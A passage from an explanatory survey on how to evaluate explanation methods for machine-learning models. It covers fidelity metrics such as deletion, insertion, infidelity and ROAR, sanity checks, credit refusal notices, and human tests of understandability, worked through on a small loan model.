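The loan model shows how the two can differ. The applicant's three inputs are all 1, and removing an input means setting it to 0.

| Ranking | Scores under deletion | Area (lower is better) | Scores under insertion | Area (higher is better) |
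|---|---|---|---|---|
| history, payslip, deposits | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.60 |
| payslip, history, deposits | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.67 |
| payslip, deposits, history | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.57 |

The ranking "payslip, history, deposits" is the best of the three under insertion and the worst under deletion. Adding a payslip raises the model's output by 0.5 for an applicant with nothing else, but removing it does not change the output for an applicant who also has deposits.

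Some explanations pick out a set of inputs, called a rationale, without ranking them. For these, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use two metrics. Let f(x) be the model's score for the full input, f(R) its score when only the rationale R remains, and f(x without R) its score when everything but the rationale remains:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

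Lower sufficiency is better, confusingly, because a small number means that the rationale alone nearly reproduces the original score. Higher comprehensiveness is better, because it means that the model's score falls a long way without the rationale. For the same applicant as before:

| Rationale | Score with only the rationale | Sufficiency | Score without the rationale | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
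| payslip | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| history | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| payslip and deposits | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

"Payslip" scores better than "history" on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness, and both results are correct. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a rationale does not specify what the reader should conclude from it. If the bank writes "payslip", the applicant may correctly infer that the payslip alone strongly supports approval. She may also wrongly infer that she would have scored lower without it. An evaluator has to decide which interpretation to test before choosing the metric.

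Naming both income documents scores better than naming "history" on both metrics, but this rationale is also longer. Naming all three inputs would give the best possible values, 0 and 0.8, but the applicant would learn nothing about which ones matter. Rationales therefore need to be the same length for a fair comparison. DeYoung and colleagues, who work with texts, turn attributions into rationales by taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, then average the scores. They also compute the scores for words ranked at random, because their size depends on the model.

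They used these metrics to measure both fidelity and plausibility on the same explanations. They compared LIME with attention weights, the numbers that set how much each word influences later steps of the computation in some language models, on seven collections of texts in which people had marked the relevant passages. Attention matched the human markings better than LIME on five of the seven, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven, so a team that compared the explanations only with human markings would usually have chosen the less faithful method. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, comprehensiveness was 0.213 for LIME and 0.036 for attention, barely above the 0.029 for a random ranking.

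Perturbation metrics are meant to measure the effect of removing an input, but the evaluator has to put another value in its place, and the result depends on that value. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average of the data, values drawn from real examples and blurred images as common choices. Suppose an applicant has a payslip, a clean history and no deposits. Setting the payslip to 0 lowers her score by 0.5. If 80% of past applicants had payslips and the evaluator uses the average, 0.8, her score falls by only 0.1. Real applicants have a payslip value of either 0 or 1, so using 0.8 also tests the model on a kind of input that was not in its training data.

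Leaving the value blank doesn't always solve the problem, because some methods fill in missing values automatically. Velmurugan and colleagues studied records of business processes with one of these, XGBoost, which is popular for data in tables. They therefore replaced important values with random ones from outside the range that the explanation had identified. With images, the problem is worse for insertion than for deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts near a real image, while insertion can start from a completely black one, far from any natural image.

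### Infidelity and redundant inputs

The metrics so far use only the ranking of the inputs or the choice of a rationale. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, also tests the numbers in a feature attribution. The evaluator changes the input by some amount I, uses the attributions φ to predict how much the output will change, and compares the prediction with the actual change:

infidelity = average over all chosen changes I of ( I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

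To compute the product I·φ, we multiply the change in each input by its attribution and add up the results. In the loan example, where removing an input means changing it from 1 to 0, this is the sum of the attributions of the removed inputs. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means every prediction was right.

Consider two attributions for the applicant with all three inputs at 1, in the order payslip, history, deposits:

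A = (0.25, 0.3, 0.25)

B = (0, 0.3, 0)

Explanation A, from SHAP, splits the credit for proof of income between the two documents. Explanation B records what happens when each input is removed on its own. The evaluator first removes one input at a time and weights each removal equally.

| Removed | Actual drop in score | A's prediction | A's squared error | B's prediction | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
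| payslip | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| history | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| deposits | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |

The average is about 0.042 for A and 0 for B, so B scores better. Now the evaluator removes the payslip and the deposits together. The score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, a drop of 0.5. A predicts 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so its infidelity is 0. B predicts no drop, so its infidelity is 0.5² = 0.25. A now scores better, even though the model, the applicant and the attributions haven't changed.

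The reversal happens because the income documents are redundant. Either one supplies the full 0.5, so removing one doesn't change the model's output, but removing both lowers it by 0.5. No attribution can match both results, because it would have to give each document 0 and also give the two a total of 0.5. Attributions assume that inputs make separate contributions that can be added up, which Jacovi and Goldberg call linearity, and "max" violates this assumption. Weighting all seven possible removals equally gives about 0.036 for A and 0.071 for B, but equal weighting is itself a choice about how much each removal should count.

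The better attribution depends on what the reader wants to know. If a loan officer suspects the payslip is forged and wants to know whether the score would hold up without it, B gives the right answer. If she wants to know how much proof of income adds to the score, B would badly mislead her. The bank could avoid the conflict by treating the two documents as a single factor, "proof of income", worth 0.5, next to a history worth 0.3. Those two numbers correctly predict how far the score falls when either factor or both are removed. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo also group related features before dividing up the score, in a method for writing refusal notices that Shanklin and colleagues analyse.

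A missing pixel in an image usually resembles its neighbours, so Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels is not very meaningful. They remove square patches instead.

The choice of perturbations also partly determines which explainer scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that removing one input at a time makes occlusion, also called feature ablation, optimal on their metric. A certain weighting over groups of inputs makes the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, optimal instead. Pereira and colleagues saw this effect with a related metric, which also changes features and compares the result with those features' attributions. Feature ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1 on this metric, which they put down to the method and the metric using similar perturbations. On a deletion-style metric, however, feature ablation scored about as well as LIME and Kernel SHAP.

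### Removing inputs and retraining

A model that has only seen whole photographs may give a strange output for one with holes in it, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a way around this, called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. The evaluator ranks the pixels of every image by their attributions and removes the same share, t, of the highest-ranked pixels from all of them. A new model then trains on the altered images, and the evaluator measures its accuracy:

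ROAR drop at t = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the model retrained without the top share t

The evaluator repeats this for larger shares. A larger drop means a better explanation, because the removed pixels must have held information that the new model could not recover. The original experiments trained five models for each explanation method at each value of t, so ROAR requires a lot of computation.

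Retraining also assumes that the old model used whatever a new one needs. Suppose a different bank's model reads only the payslip, and nearly all of the bank's applicants have either both income documents or neither. An explanation that names the payslip is correct, but a new model trained without payslips will learn to read the deposits and be almost as accurate. The ROAR paper acknowledges that when inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. According to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR indicates how well an explainer finds the important features of a dataset more than how well it describes one particular model. ROAR is therefore a poor choice for a bank that has to explain the model it uses.

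*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained model can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue to the label. If an explainer always marks the outline of a bird, the hole will be shaped like a bird, which the new model can learn to recognize. The smoothness of a heatmap also affects its score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that one method slightly trailed two others with smoother heatmaps, and caught up when the researchers smoothed its heatmaps too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry attributions. Smoothing can therefore improve a method's ROAR score without making its explanations match the model any better.

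### Comparing explanations with a known answer

Evaluators can avoid these problems if they already know what the model relies on. They can run the explainer on a model that is readable by design, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with LIME. Or they can build a dataset in which only certain features determine the correct label, train a model on it and see whether the explainer picks out those features. If the explainer names k features, a simple score is:

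precision = number of named features that are truly relevant ÷ k

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues links 119 publications to tests on datasets with a known answer, the most common kind of test it covers. Only 12 publications use readable models.

Building a dataset does not guarantee that the model will use the intended features. If the X-ray researchers had added an artificial shadow to the lungs of every pneumonia patient and forgotten about the letter, an explainer that correctly pointed to the letter would have failed their test. The "known answer" must therefore describe what the model uses, and the researchers need to confirm that the model responds to the shadow, for example by moving or deleting it. Human markings cannot replace this check. Dembinsky and colleagues list tests against known answers under both plausibility and fidelity, and which of the two a test measures depends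 on where the answer comes from.

Even complete knowledge of a model may not produce a single correct attribution. The loan formula is known exactly, yet it allows both A and B. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually the wrong question, because each method depends on choices about what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare it with. Known answers are most useful for detecting clear-cut errors. For example, an attribution that assigned zero to credit history would be wrong about the loan model, because removing only the history lowers this applicant's score by 0.3.

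### Randomizing the model

A much simpler test can detect explanations that have nothing to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that destroying what a network has learned should change any explanation that reflects it. They tested several popular heatmap methods in two ways.

The parameter randomization test replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back towards the input. After each step, it compared a new heatmap for the same image with the original. Another version of the test randomized one layer at a time and left the others unchanged. The data randomization test shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might carry the label "shirt", and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, this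 network did no better than guessing. The test then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

To measure similarity, they used several statistics, including the rank correlation between the pixels of the two heatmaps:

similarity = rank correlation between φ(original model, x) and φ(randomized model, x)

A value near 1 is bad because it means the heatmap has hardly changed. Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. In the parameter test, its heatmaps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues found such heatmaps strikingly similar to the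 output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. The heatmaps look convincing because these outlines follow the object in the picture.

Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a reference image and the real one, and people could still make out the shape of a bird in its output after the researchers had randomized several layers. The rank correlation also stayed high when the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. When they included this, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, a change that a person looking at the picture would have missed.

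Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement, because an explainer that produced a different meaningless pattern for each set of model parameters would also pass. Failing is more informative, but it also depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object on an empty background, the heatmaps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good heatmap should highlight the object its network was trained to name and differ from the heatmap of a random network. On these images, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed, so the checks were no longer a reason to prefer one over the other.

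## Why fidelity scores disagree, and how the metrics are tested

Two fidelity metrics applied to the same explanations can easily produce different winners. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three explainers were compared on a network that recognizes digits pasted onto photographs. Plain gradients came first on one fidelity metric and last on another.

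Conflicts like this have at least three sources. The metrics may suit different questions about the model, so the evaluator has to choose one. The procedure may create an artefact, for example when the model reacts to how strange an altered image looks. Or the measurement may be unreliable, so that the ranking changes from one image to the next.

### Metrics for different questions

Shanklin and colleagues break a fidelity test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements into one score. Infidelity applies chosen changes to the input, computes the squared error for each and averages the errors. Comprehensiveness uses only one altered input, so there is nothing to combine.

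They rewrite eight metrics in this form and sort them into three groups. Some metrics check whether attributions predict changes in the output. Others check whether the output changes when the evaluator disturbs the inputs named in the explanation. The rest check whether those inputs are enough to keep the score high, or whether disturbing only the other inputs leaves the score unchanged.

Shanklin and colleagues construct a model to show that such metrics can conflict even without measurement error. The model has four yes/no inputs and outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing each input on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The table compares three attributions. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two highest-ranked inputs in each.

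| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one test. The attribution in the top row gives the exact effect of removing each input alone, but its two highest-ranked inputs produce a score of only 1 out of 20 by themselves. More data would not settle which attribution is best, because every number in the table is already exact.

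Shanklin and colleagues conclude that most disagreement among these metrics comes from differences in what people take an explanation to mean. Their analysis covers only metrics that change the inputs of a fixed model, so it leaves out ROAR, which retrains the model. Because they reproduce each metric exactly as its designers defined it, their analysis can show that two definitions differ, but not whether either procedure works well in practice.

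### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders must tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, but the law does not prescribe a method for finding them. Under the Wells Fargo method, the bank groups related inputs into factors and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice names those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the legal setting justifies the reference profile and the way the method divides joint effects.

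The choice of reference profile can change the reasons a bank gives for refusing an applicant. Suppose an applicant has five years of credit history, people who narrowly qualify have six on average, and the strongest applicants have twenty. Her history looks like a serious problem only when compared with the strongest applicants. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference in this setting should be an approved profile close to the cut-off. The notice has to explain why the bank refused her instead of approving her, and one of its purposes is to show her where she fell short. One example in the official guidance also compares the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score. But the other example uses the average of all applicants, so the law favours a reference near the cut-off without requiring one. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, although its published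 illustration uses a profile well inside the approved range.

The law is less helpful for factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 points and 2.5 points, respectively.

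| Factor | Shapley share | Drop in risk if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. If the credit use figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help her more than fixing either named factor.

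Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case, but it would fail if either factor were enough to add the 4 points, as either of the two income documents was in the loan model. The notice would then mention neither factor. The law requires the actual principal reasons but doesn't specify how to rank factors that share an effect. Shanklin and colleagues do not answer this question, and they do not examine the method's other two choices, the rule for judging responses and the way of combining them.

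### Replacement values and unnatural inputs

In a credit notice, the reference profile is part of the question, because the applicant wants to know how she differs from someone who qualified. In an image test, however, a grey patch over a dog's ear only stands for "missing". If the ranking of explainers changes when random noise replaces the grey, that change is an artefact of how the test represents missing pixels.

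Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, looked for this artefact in a standard image classifier. They scored more than a dozen explainers with deletion and insertion, using 11 replacement values, including black, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed so much with the replacement value that they consider it unreliable for comparing explainers. A developer could make a favourite explainer look good by choosing a replacement value that suits it.

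The same problem arises in a model simple enough to check by hand. Take

output = 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5

Suppose a linear model outputs 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so b seems more important. If the evaluator instead shifts each input by 0.5, a changes the output by 1.5 and b by only 0.5, so a seems more important. An explainer that reports the weights (3 and 1) matches the ranking from shifting, while one that multiplies weights by values (3 and 5) matches the ranking from zeroing. Picard and colleagues offer a proof that, for all linear models, setting inputs to zero favours explainers that multiply weights by values, and adding noise favours those that report weights alone. Their noise only increases the inputs, which reverses the best order for deletion, but they are right that this order depends on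 the weights alone.

Insertion gave a much steadier ranking, but the steadiness came from an artefact. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were highly unnatural to the network, while most of the deletion score came from fairly natural ones. Picard and colleagues measured this by comparing the network's internal response to each altered image with its response to the nearest ordinary image. Insertion starts from an image with no content, so explainers score well if they quickly restore something the network recognizes. The same artefact can affect every version of the test, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that a metric works.

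A good replacement value would remove information and keep the image natural, but the values tested did one better at the expense of the other. Many also failed as blank inputs, because the network confidently assigned a class to images made entirely of replacement pixels. Filling the gap with a realistic, computer-generated patch can make a correct explainer seem wrong. Suppose a model recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If the explainer marks the snow and the generator fills the gap with more snow, the model's output won't change, as if the snow didn't matter.

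Picard and colleagues propose designing a replacement image for each model, one that brings the activity just before the network's last layer to zero. This balanced removing information against keeping images natural better, but it requires access to the network's internals. In earlier work with six explainers, subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score had looked like a simpler solution. When Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 explainers and 10 replacement values, the ranking of explainers was unstable again.

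### A score that stayed near 0.62

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar. The data had 253 records with 83 features each. They replaced the k highest-ranked features with their averages and calculated:

fidelity at k = 1 − |original output − new output| ÷ |original output|

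For an XGBoost model explained by SHAP, the average score was 0.620 whether they replaced 3 features or 82. With LIME, the score went from 0.622 to 0.620. They conclude the model was so confident that the metric could no longer distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

The flat score is consistent with that conclusion, but also with the opposite one. If the model really depended on only three features and the explainer found them, the explanation would be excellent, yet the score would be just as flat because replacing the other 79 would make no further difference. The audit could have tested this by also replacing three features at random. If that moved the output just as much, the score would not be evidence about the explanation's quality, but if it hardly moved the output, the explainer had found features that matter. The average of 0.62 also doesn't show how individual outputs changed.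 Every output could have fallen by 38%, or about four in ten could have fallen to zero while the rest stayed the same.

The direction of the scale is another problem. Under the formula, a score near 1 means that replacing the features barely changed the output, which counts against an explanation that identifies those features as important. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret it the other way. For their neural network, LIME's top three features scored 0.984, which they take as proof that those features matter, but replacing them changed the output by less than 2% on average. Replacing SHAP's top three changed it by about 16%.

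This affects the audit's final "Trust Score", the average of fidelity and stability. For that network, LIME scores 0.812 and SHAP scores 0.729. If higher fidelity instead meant a larger change in output, SHAP would lead by about 0.47 to 0.43. A team that saw only the Trust Score could therefore choose the wrong explainer for this network.

### Testing the metrics

A metric is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Checking validity requires knowing the model's true reasons, but an evaluator can check reliability without knowing them. This is useful because an unreliable metric cannot be valid.

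For *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed reliability checks from psychological testing. They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, then applied four explainers and an edge detector to 10,000 test images. The edge detector ignores the network, so a good fidelity metric should rank it low. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well a metric's rankings agreed across images:

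alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

A value of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means random rankings. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector.

Low agreement can occur even with a perfect metric, because an explainer may really work better on frogs than on trucks, which would change the rankings from image to image. But Tomsett and colleagues also found a failure that this can't explain. The edge detector, which doesn't use the model, scored badly when they removed the most important pixels first, as it should, but was among the best when they removed the least important first. This happened because an edge detector gives low importance to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those with an average colour hardly affects the network.

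Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one task, and they present their results as proof only that such metrics can fail. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, a 2024 benchmark of eight explainers on six network designs and four datasets, also found that different settings can produce different rankings.

Hedström and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure called MetaQuantus. The evaluator first makes small changes to the input or the model that leave the prediction intact, and checks that the fidelity score stays about the same. The evaluator then makes larger, disruptive changes and checks that the score clearly changes. A metric that fails either check is suspect. Hedström and colleagues accept that passing both does not establish validity, since the metric may still measure the wrong thing.

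Researchers also tested explainers on different data and models, which made the results hard to compare. In *M4*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) applied the same fidelity metrics to images and texts, and to more than ten networks. A common benchmark makes scores easier to compare, but any fault in the metrics affects every comparison.

More recently, *XAI-Units* (2025) returns to models with known answers. It pairs datasets with models that each have a specific behaviour, such as inputs that interact, inputs that cancel each other out, or outputs that jump. This resembles unit testing in software, where programmers check one small function at a time. An evaluator can see which behaviour an explainer gets wrong, and could also use such models to catch a metric that scores the wrong attribution higher than the right one.

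### Better overlap with a lesion

Medical researchers often judge a heatmap by how well it overlaps with a tumour that a radiologist has outlined, which measures plausibility. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether better overlap comes with better fidelity. They trained two versions of a network to recognize three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scans from 233 patients. One version had ordinary training, and the other was also trained to keep its heatmaps consistent when an image was flipped or cropped.

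| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| brightest point of the heatmap inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Overlap improved on both measures, but one fidelity metric improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better overlap does not show better fidelity. The insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, which would also happen if the second network were more confident in general. The difference between the two scores is 0.37 for both networks, so these metrics provide no evidence that the second network's heatmaps are more accurate.

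Earlier work on the same scans had shown that a model can identify the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour. A heatmap that overlaps poorly with the tumour may therefore still accurately show what the model used. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, though the heatmap's brightest point was inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. The experiment used one dataset, one type of network and one random seed, and the differences in fidelity scores were no larger than the variation between groups of patients. This is too little evidence to show that consistency training never improves fidelity, but one counterexample is enough to rule out using overlap as a substitute for fidelity.

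### Defining the question before scoring

*Explainable AI needs formalization*, by Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), argues that researchers usually invent an explanation method first and look for uses afterwards. LIME's inventors, for example, never defined which features it should highlight, so a feature came to count as important because LIME highlighted it. A fidelity score is hard to interpret without a definition of a correct explanation.

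Their main example is the suppressor variable, an input that is unrelated to the outcome but helps the model correct another input. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure, age also raises it, and the disease is equally common at all ages. A model can subtract the effect of age to isolate the effect of the disease. If the disease has added 10 points and age 30, the model computes 40 − 30 = 10. When an evaluator sets the age effect to zero, the output rises to 40. A removal metric therefore gives a high score to an explanation that names age, and a doctor who reads it may wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

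The altered patient is also impossible, because if she were younger, her blood pressure would be lower too. The model's output would then stay at 10. The metric changes one input and holds the other fixed, although in reality they change together. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that can give importance to suppressors. Readable models have the same problem, because the weight on age is just as easy to misread when it is in plain view.

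An explanation that names age is correct if the model does use age, and that is enough for an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model needs. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex needs to know more, because the model may be using sex to predict performance or to remove the effect of sex from another input. These call for different responses, and the regulator needs to know how the data came about to tell them apart. Haufe and colleagues therefore consider fidelity insufficient for many of the purposes people have in mind, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or finding the causes of a disease.

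They propose that developers first find out what users need to know, then define the problem formally, and only then design a method. Developers would next analyze the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers, and check qualities such as stability last. They admit that nobody can formally prove that a definition matches what users wanted, and that artificial data cannot cover every real situation.

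### Screening with imperfect metrics

Researchers who still use fidelity metrics generally accept that they are imperfect and use them to find explanations that need a closer look. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. Pereira and colleagues chose metrics suited to tabular data and left out those that measure overlap with a region, since a table has no regions. One of their fidelity metrics existed only for images, so they formatted each row as an image, with each feature as a pixel.

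*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) checks whether explanations are consistent with the model's behaviour, without assuming any true explanation. For example, if an explanation ranks one feature above another, shifting the higher-ranked feature should move the prediction more. The paper tests explanations of the most accurate of 85 models for each of two datasets, house prices and wine quality, and compares the results with those for random attributions.

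| Check | House prices: SHAP | House prices: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rank correlation between attributions and effects (random: about 0) | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| top feature fails to move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| attributions of the top two features out of proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

SHAP and LIME were both much better than random, so their rankings contain real information about these models. The attribution sizes were less reliable, since they were often out of proportion even for the top two features.

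Spieker and colleagues treat a violation as a reason for further analysis, not as proof that the explainer failed. For example, in the model 3a + b, with a = 1, b = 5 and zero as the reference for both, SHAP correctly gives b the larger contribution, but an equal shift in both inputs changes the output more through a. SHAP would fail the first check even though its explanation is correct. An evaluator should therefore check whether the test measures the same thing as the explanation before rejecting the explainer.

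## Understandability: whether people can work out what the model does

To test understandability, an evaluator gives people an explanation and checks what they can do with it, such as whether applicants can use the bank's formula to predict a decision. Fidelity metrics can't show this because they don't involve people.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and some of their accounts describe mental states that nobody can observe. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, suggest describing understanding through abilities that researchers can test. They sort these abilities into six clusters, which they illustrate with a hiring system that ranks job applicants. The least demanding is recognizing what an output means, for instance that "10" is an applicant's rank.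 The most demanding is designing such a system, and they knew of no experiment that had tested this. Most tests of explanations measure abilities from the other four clusters.

| Ability | Example with the loan model | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| predicting | say whether the model will approve a particular applicant | forward simulation |
| intervening | name a change that would turn a refusal into an approval | counterfactual simulation |
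| explaining | state that the model requires one proof of income | open questions, marked against the known rule |
| assessing | suspect that the model is wrong about a self-employed applicant | failure prediction |

People can have one of these abilities without the others. A loan officer may notice that a refusal looks odd even though she couldn't have predicted it. A student who has memorized the formula can predict every decision, but he can't tell which ones are bad if he knows nothing about lending. Speith and colleagues recommend choosing the ability that the purpose requires. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs to judge whether her sex counted against her, while a developer repairing an unfair system needs to know what to change.

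Feeling that one understands a model is different from having any of these abilities. Speith and colleagues cite experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to explain how everyday objects work and found that they consistently overestimated their understanding. Chromik and colleagues saw something similar with explanations of AI, where participants rated their understanding lower after being tested on it.

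### Predicting the output

Forward simulation can be too easy if participants predict the same output that the explanation describes. LIME's explanations, for example, can include the model's predicted probability, so a participant could copy the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another.

The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal records to predict whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs but no explanations, then predicted its outputs for up to 32 new cases. Next they studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. The researchers measured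 the change in participants' accuracy.

Hase and Bansal also chose test cases so that the model was right about half of them and wrong about the rest. Otherwise, participants could have ignored the model and judged for themselves whether each review was positive, and their answers would usually have matched an accurate model's output.

The study tested five kinds of explanation. Combining the results of forward and counterfactual simulation showed that LIME raised accuracy on the personal records by about 11 percentage points, plus or minus 9. No other method clearly helped on either dataset, though the margins of error were too wide to rule out moderate benefits. No group took the test twice without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain. That part was probably small, since several methods produced almost no gain.

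### Forward simulation on the loan model

The choice of test cases can decide the result even if participants make no mistakes. Suppose one reader sees attribution A and another sees attribution B for the applicant who has all three inputs and scores 0.9. Both attributions give the history 0.3, but A also gives each income document 0.25, while B gives each 0. To predict the decision for a new applicant, each reader starts at 0.9, subtracts the values of any inputs the applicant lacks, and predicts approval if at least 0.5 remains.

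| The new applicant has | Model | Prediction from A | Prediction from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.9, approve | 0.9, approve | 0.9, approve |
| payslip and history | 0.9, approve | 0.65, approve | 0.9, approve |
| deposits and history | 0.9, approve | 0.65, approve | 0.9, approve |
| payslip and deposits | 0.6, approve | 0.6, approve | 0.6, approve |
| payslip only | 0.6, approve | 0.35, refuse (wrong) | 0.6, approve |
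| deposits only | 0.6, approve | 0.35, refuse (wrong) | 0.6, approve |
| history only | 0.4, refuse | 0.4, refuse | 0.9, approve (wrong) |
| nothing | 0.1, refuse | 0.1, refuse | 0.6, approve (wrong) |

Both readers get six of the eight decisions right. The reader of A fails when the history and exactly one income document are missing, and the reader of B fails when both income documents are missing. If the evaluator tested only applicants with a clean history, the reader of A would get all four decisions right and the reader of B would get three. If the evaluator tested only applicants with some proof of income, the reader of B would get all six right and the reader of A would get four.

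The reader of B predicts approval every time, so someone who had never seen an explanation could do as well by always answering "approve". An evaluator can expose this by making half of the test cases refusals. If the cases within each half were equally common, the reader of A would be right 83% of the time and the reader of B 50%. But if the evaluator asked for the exact score instead of the decision, the reader of B would be right in six cases and the reader of A in four.

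Neither reader made an arithmetic mistake, so their wrong predictions came from applying the attributions to applicants they did not fit. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares people's predictions with both the AI model and the simpler model used to explain it. Both readers here would score eight out of eight against the simpler model. Scoring a test both ways helps a team tell whether participants misread the explanation or correctly followed one that did not match the AI model, but this works only if the explanation produces predictions of its own.

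The reader of B also assumed that losing both documents would matter as little as losing one, which B does not state. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations to prevent such inferences. The bank could pair B with the statement that the score would fall by 0.5 if both documents were missing.

### Saying what would change the output

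Counterfactual simulation has two common forms. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed having participants change an input themselves to get a different output. Hase and Bansal showed participants an input, its output and an edited version of the input, then asked what the model would do with the edited version. The second form is easier to run and mark, but participants don't have to think of a change on their own.

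Accuracy on this test rose by about 9.5 points when explanations were based on a prototype, which is a similar example that the model had learned to compare new inputs with. This gain and LIME's were the only statistically significant results among the 20 comparisons that Hase and Bansal report. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, so neither finding is secure until it is replicated.

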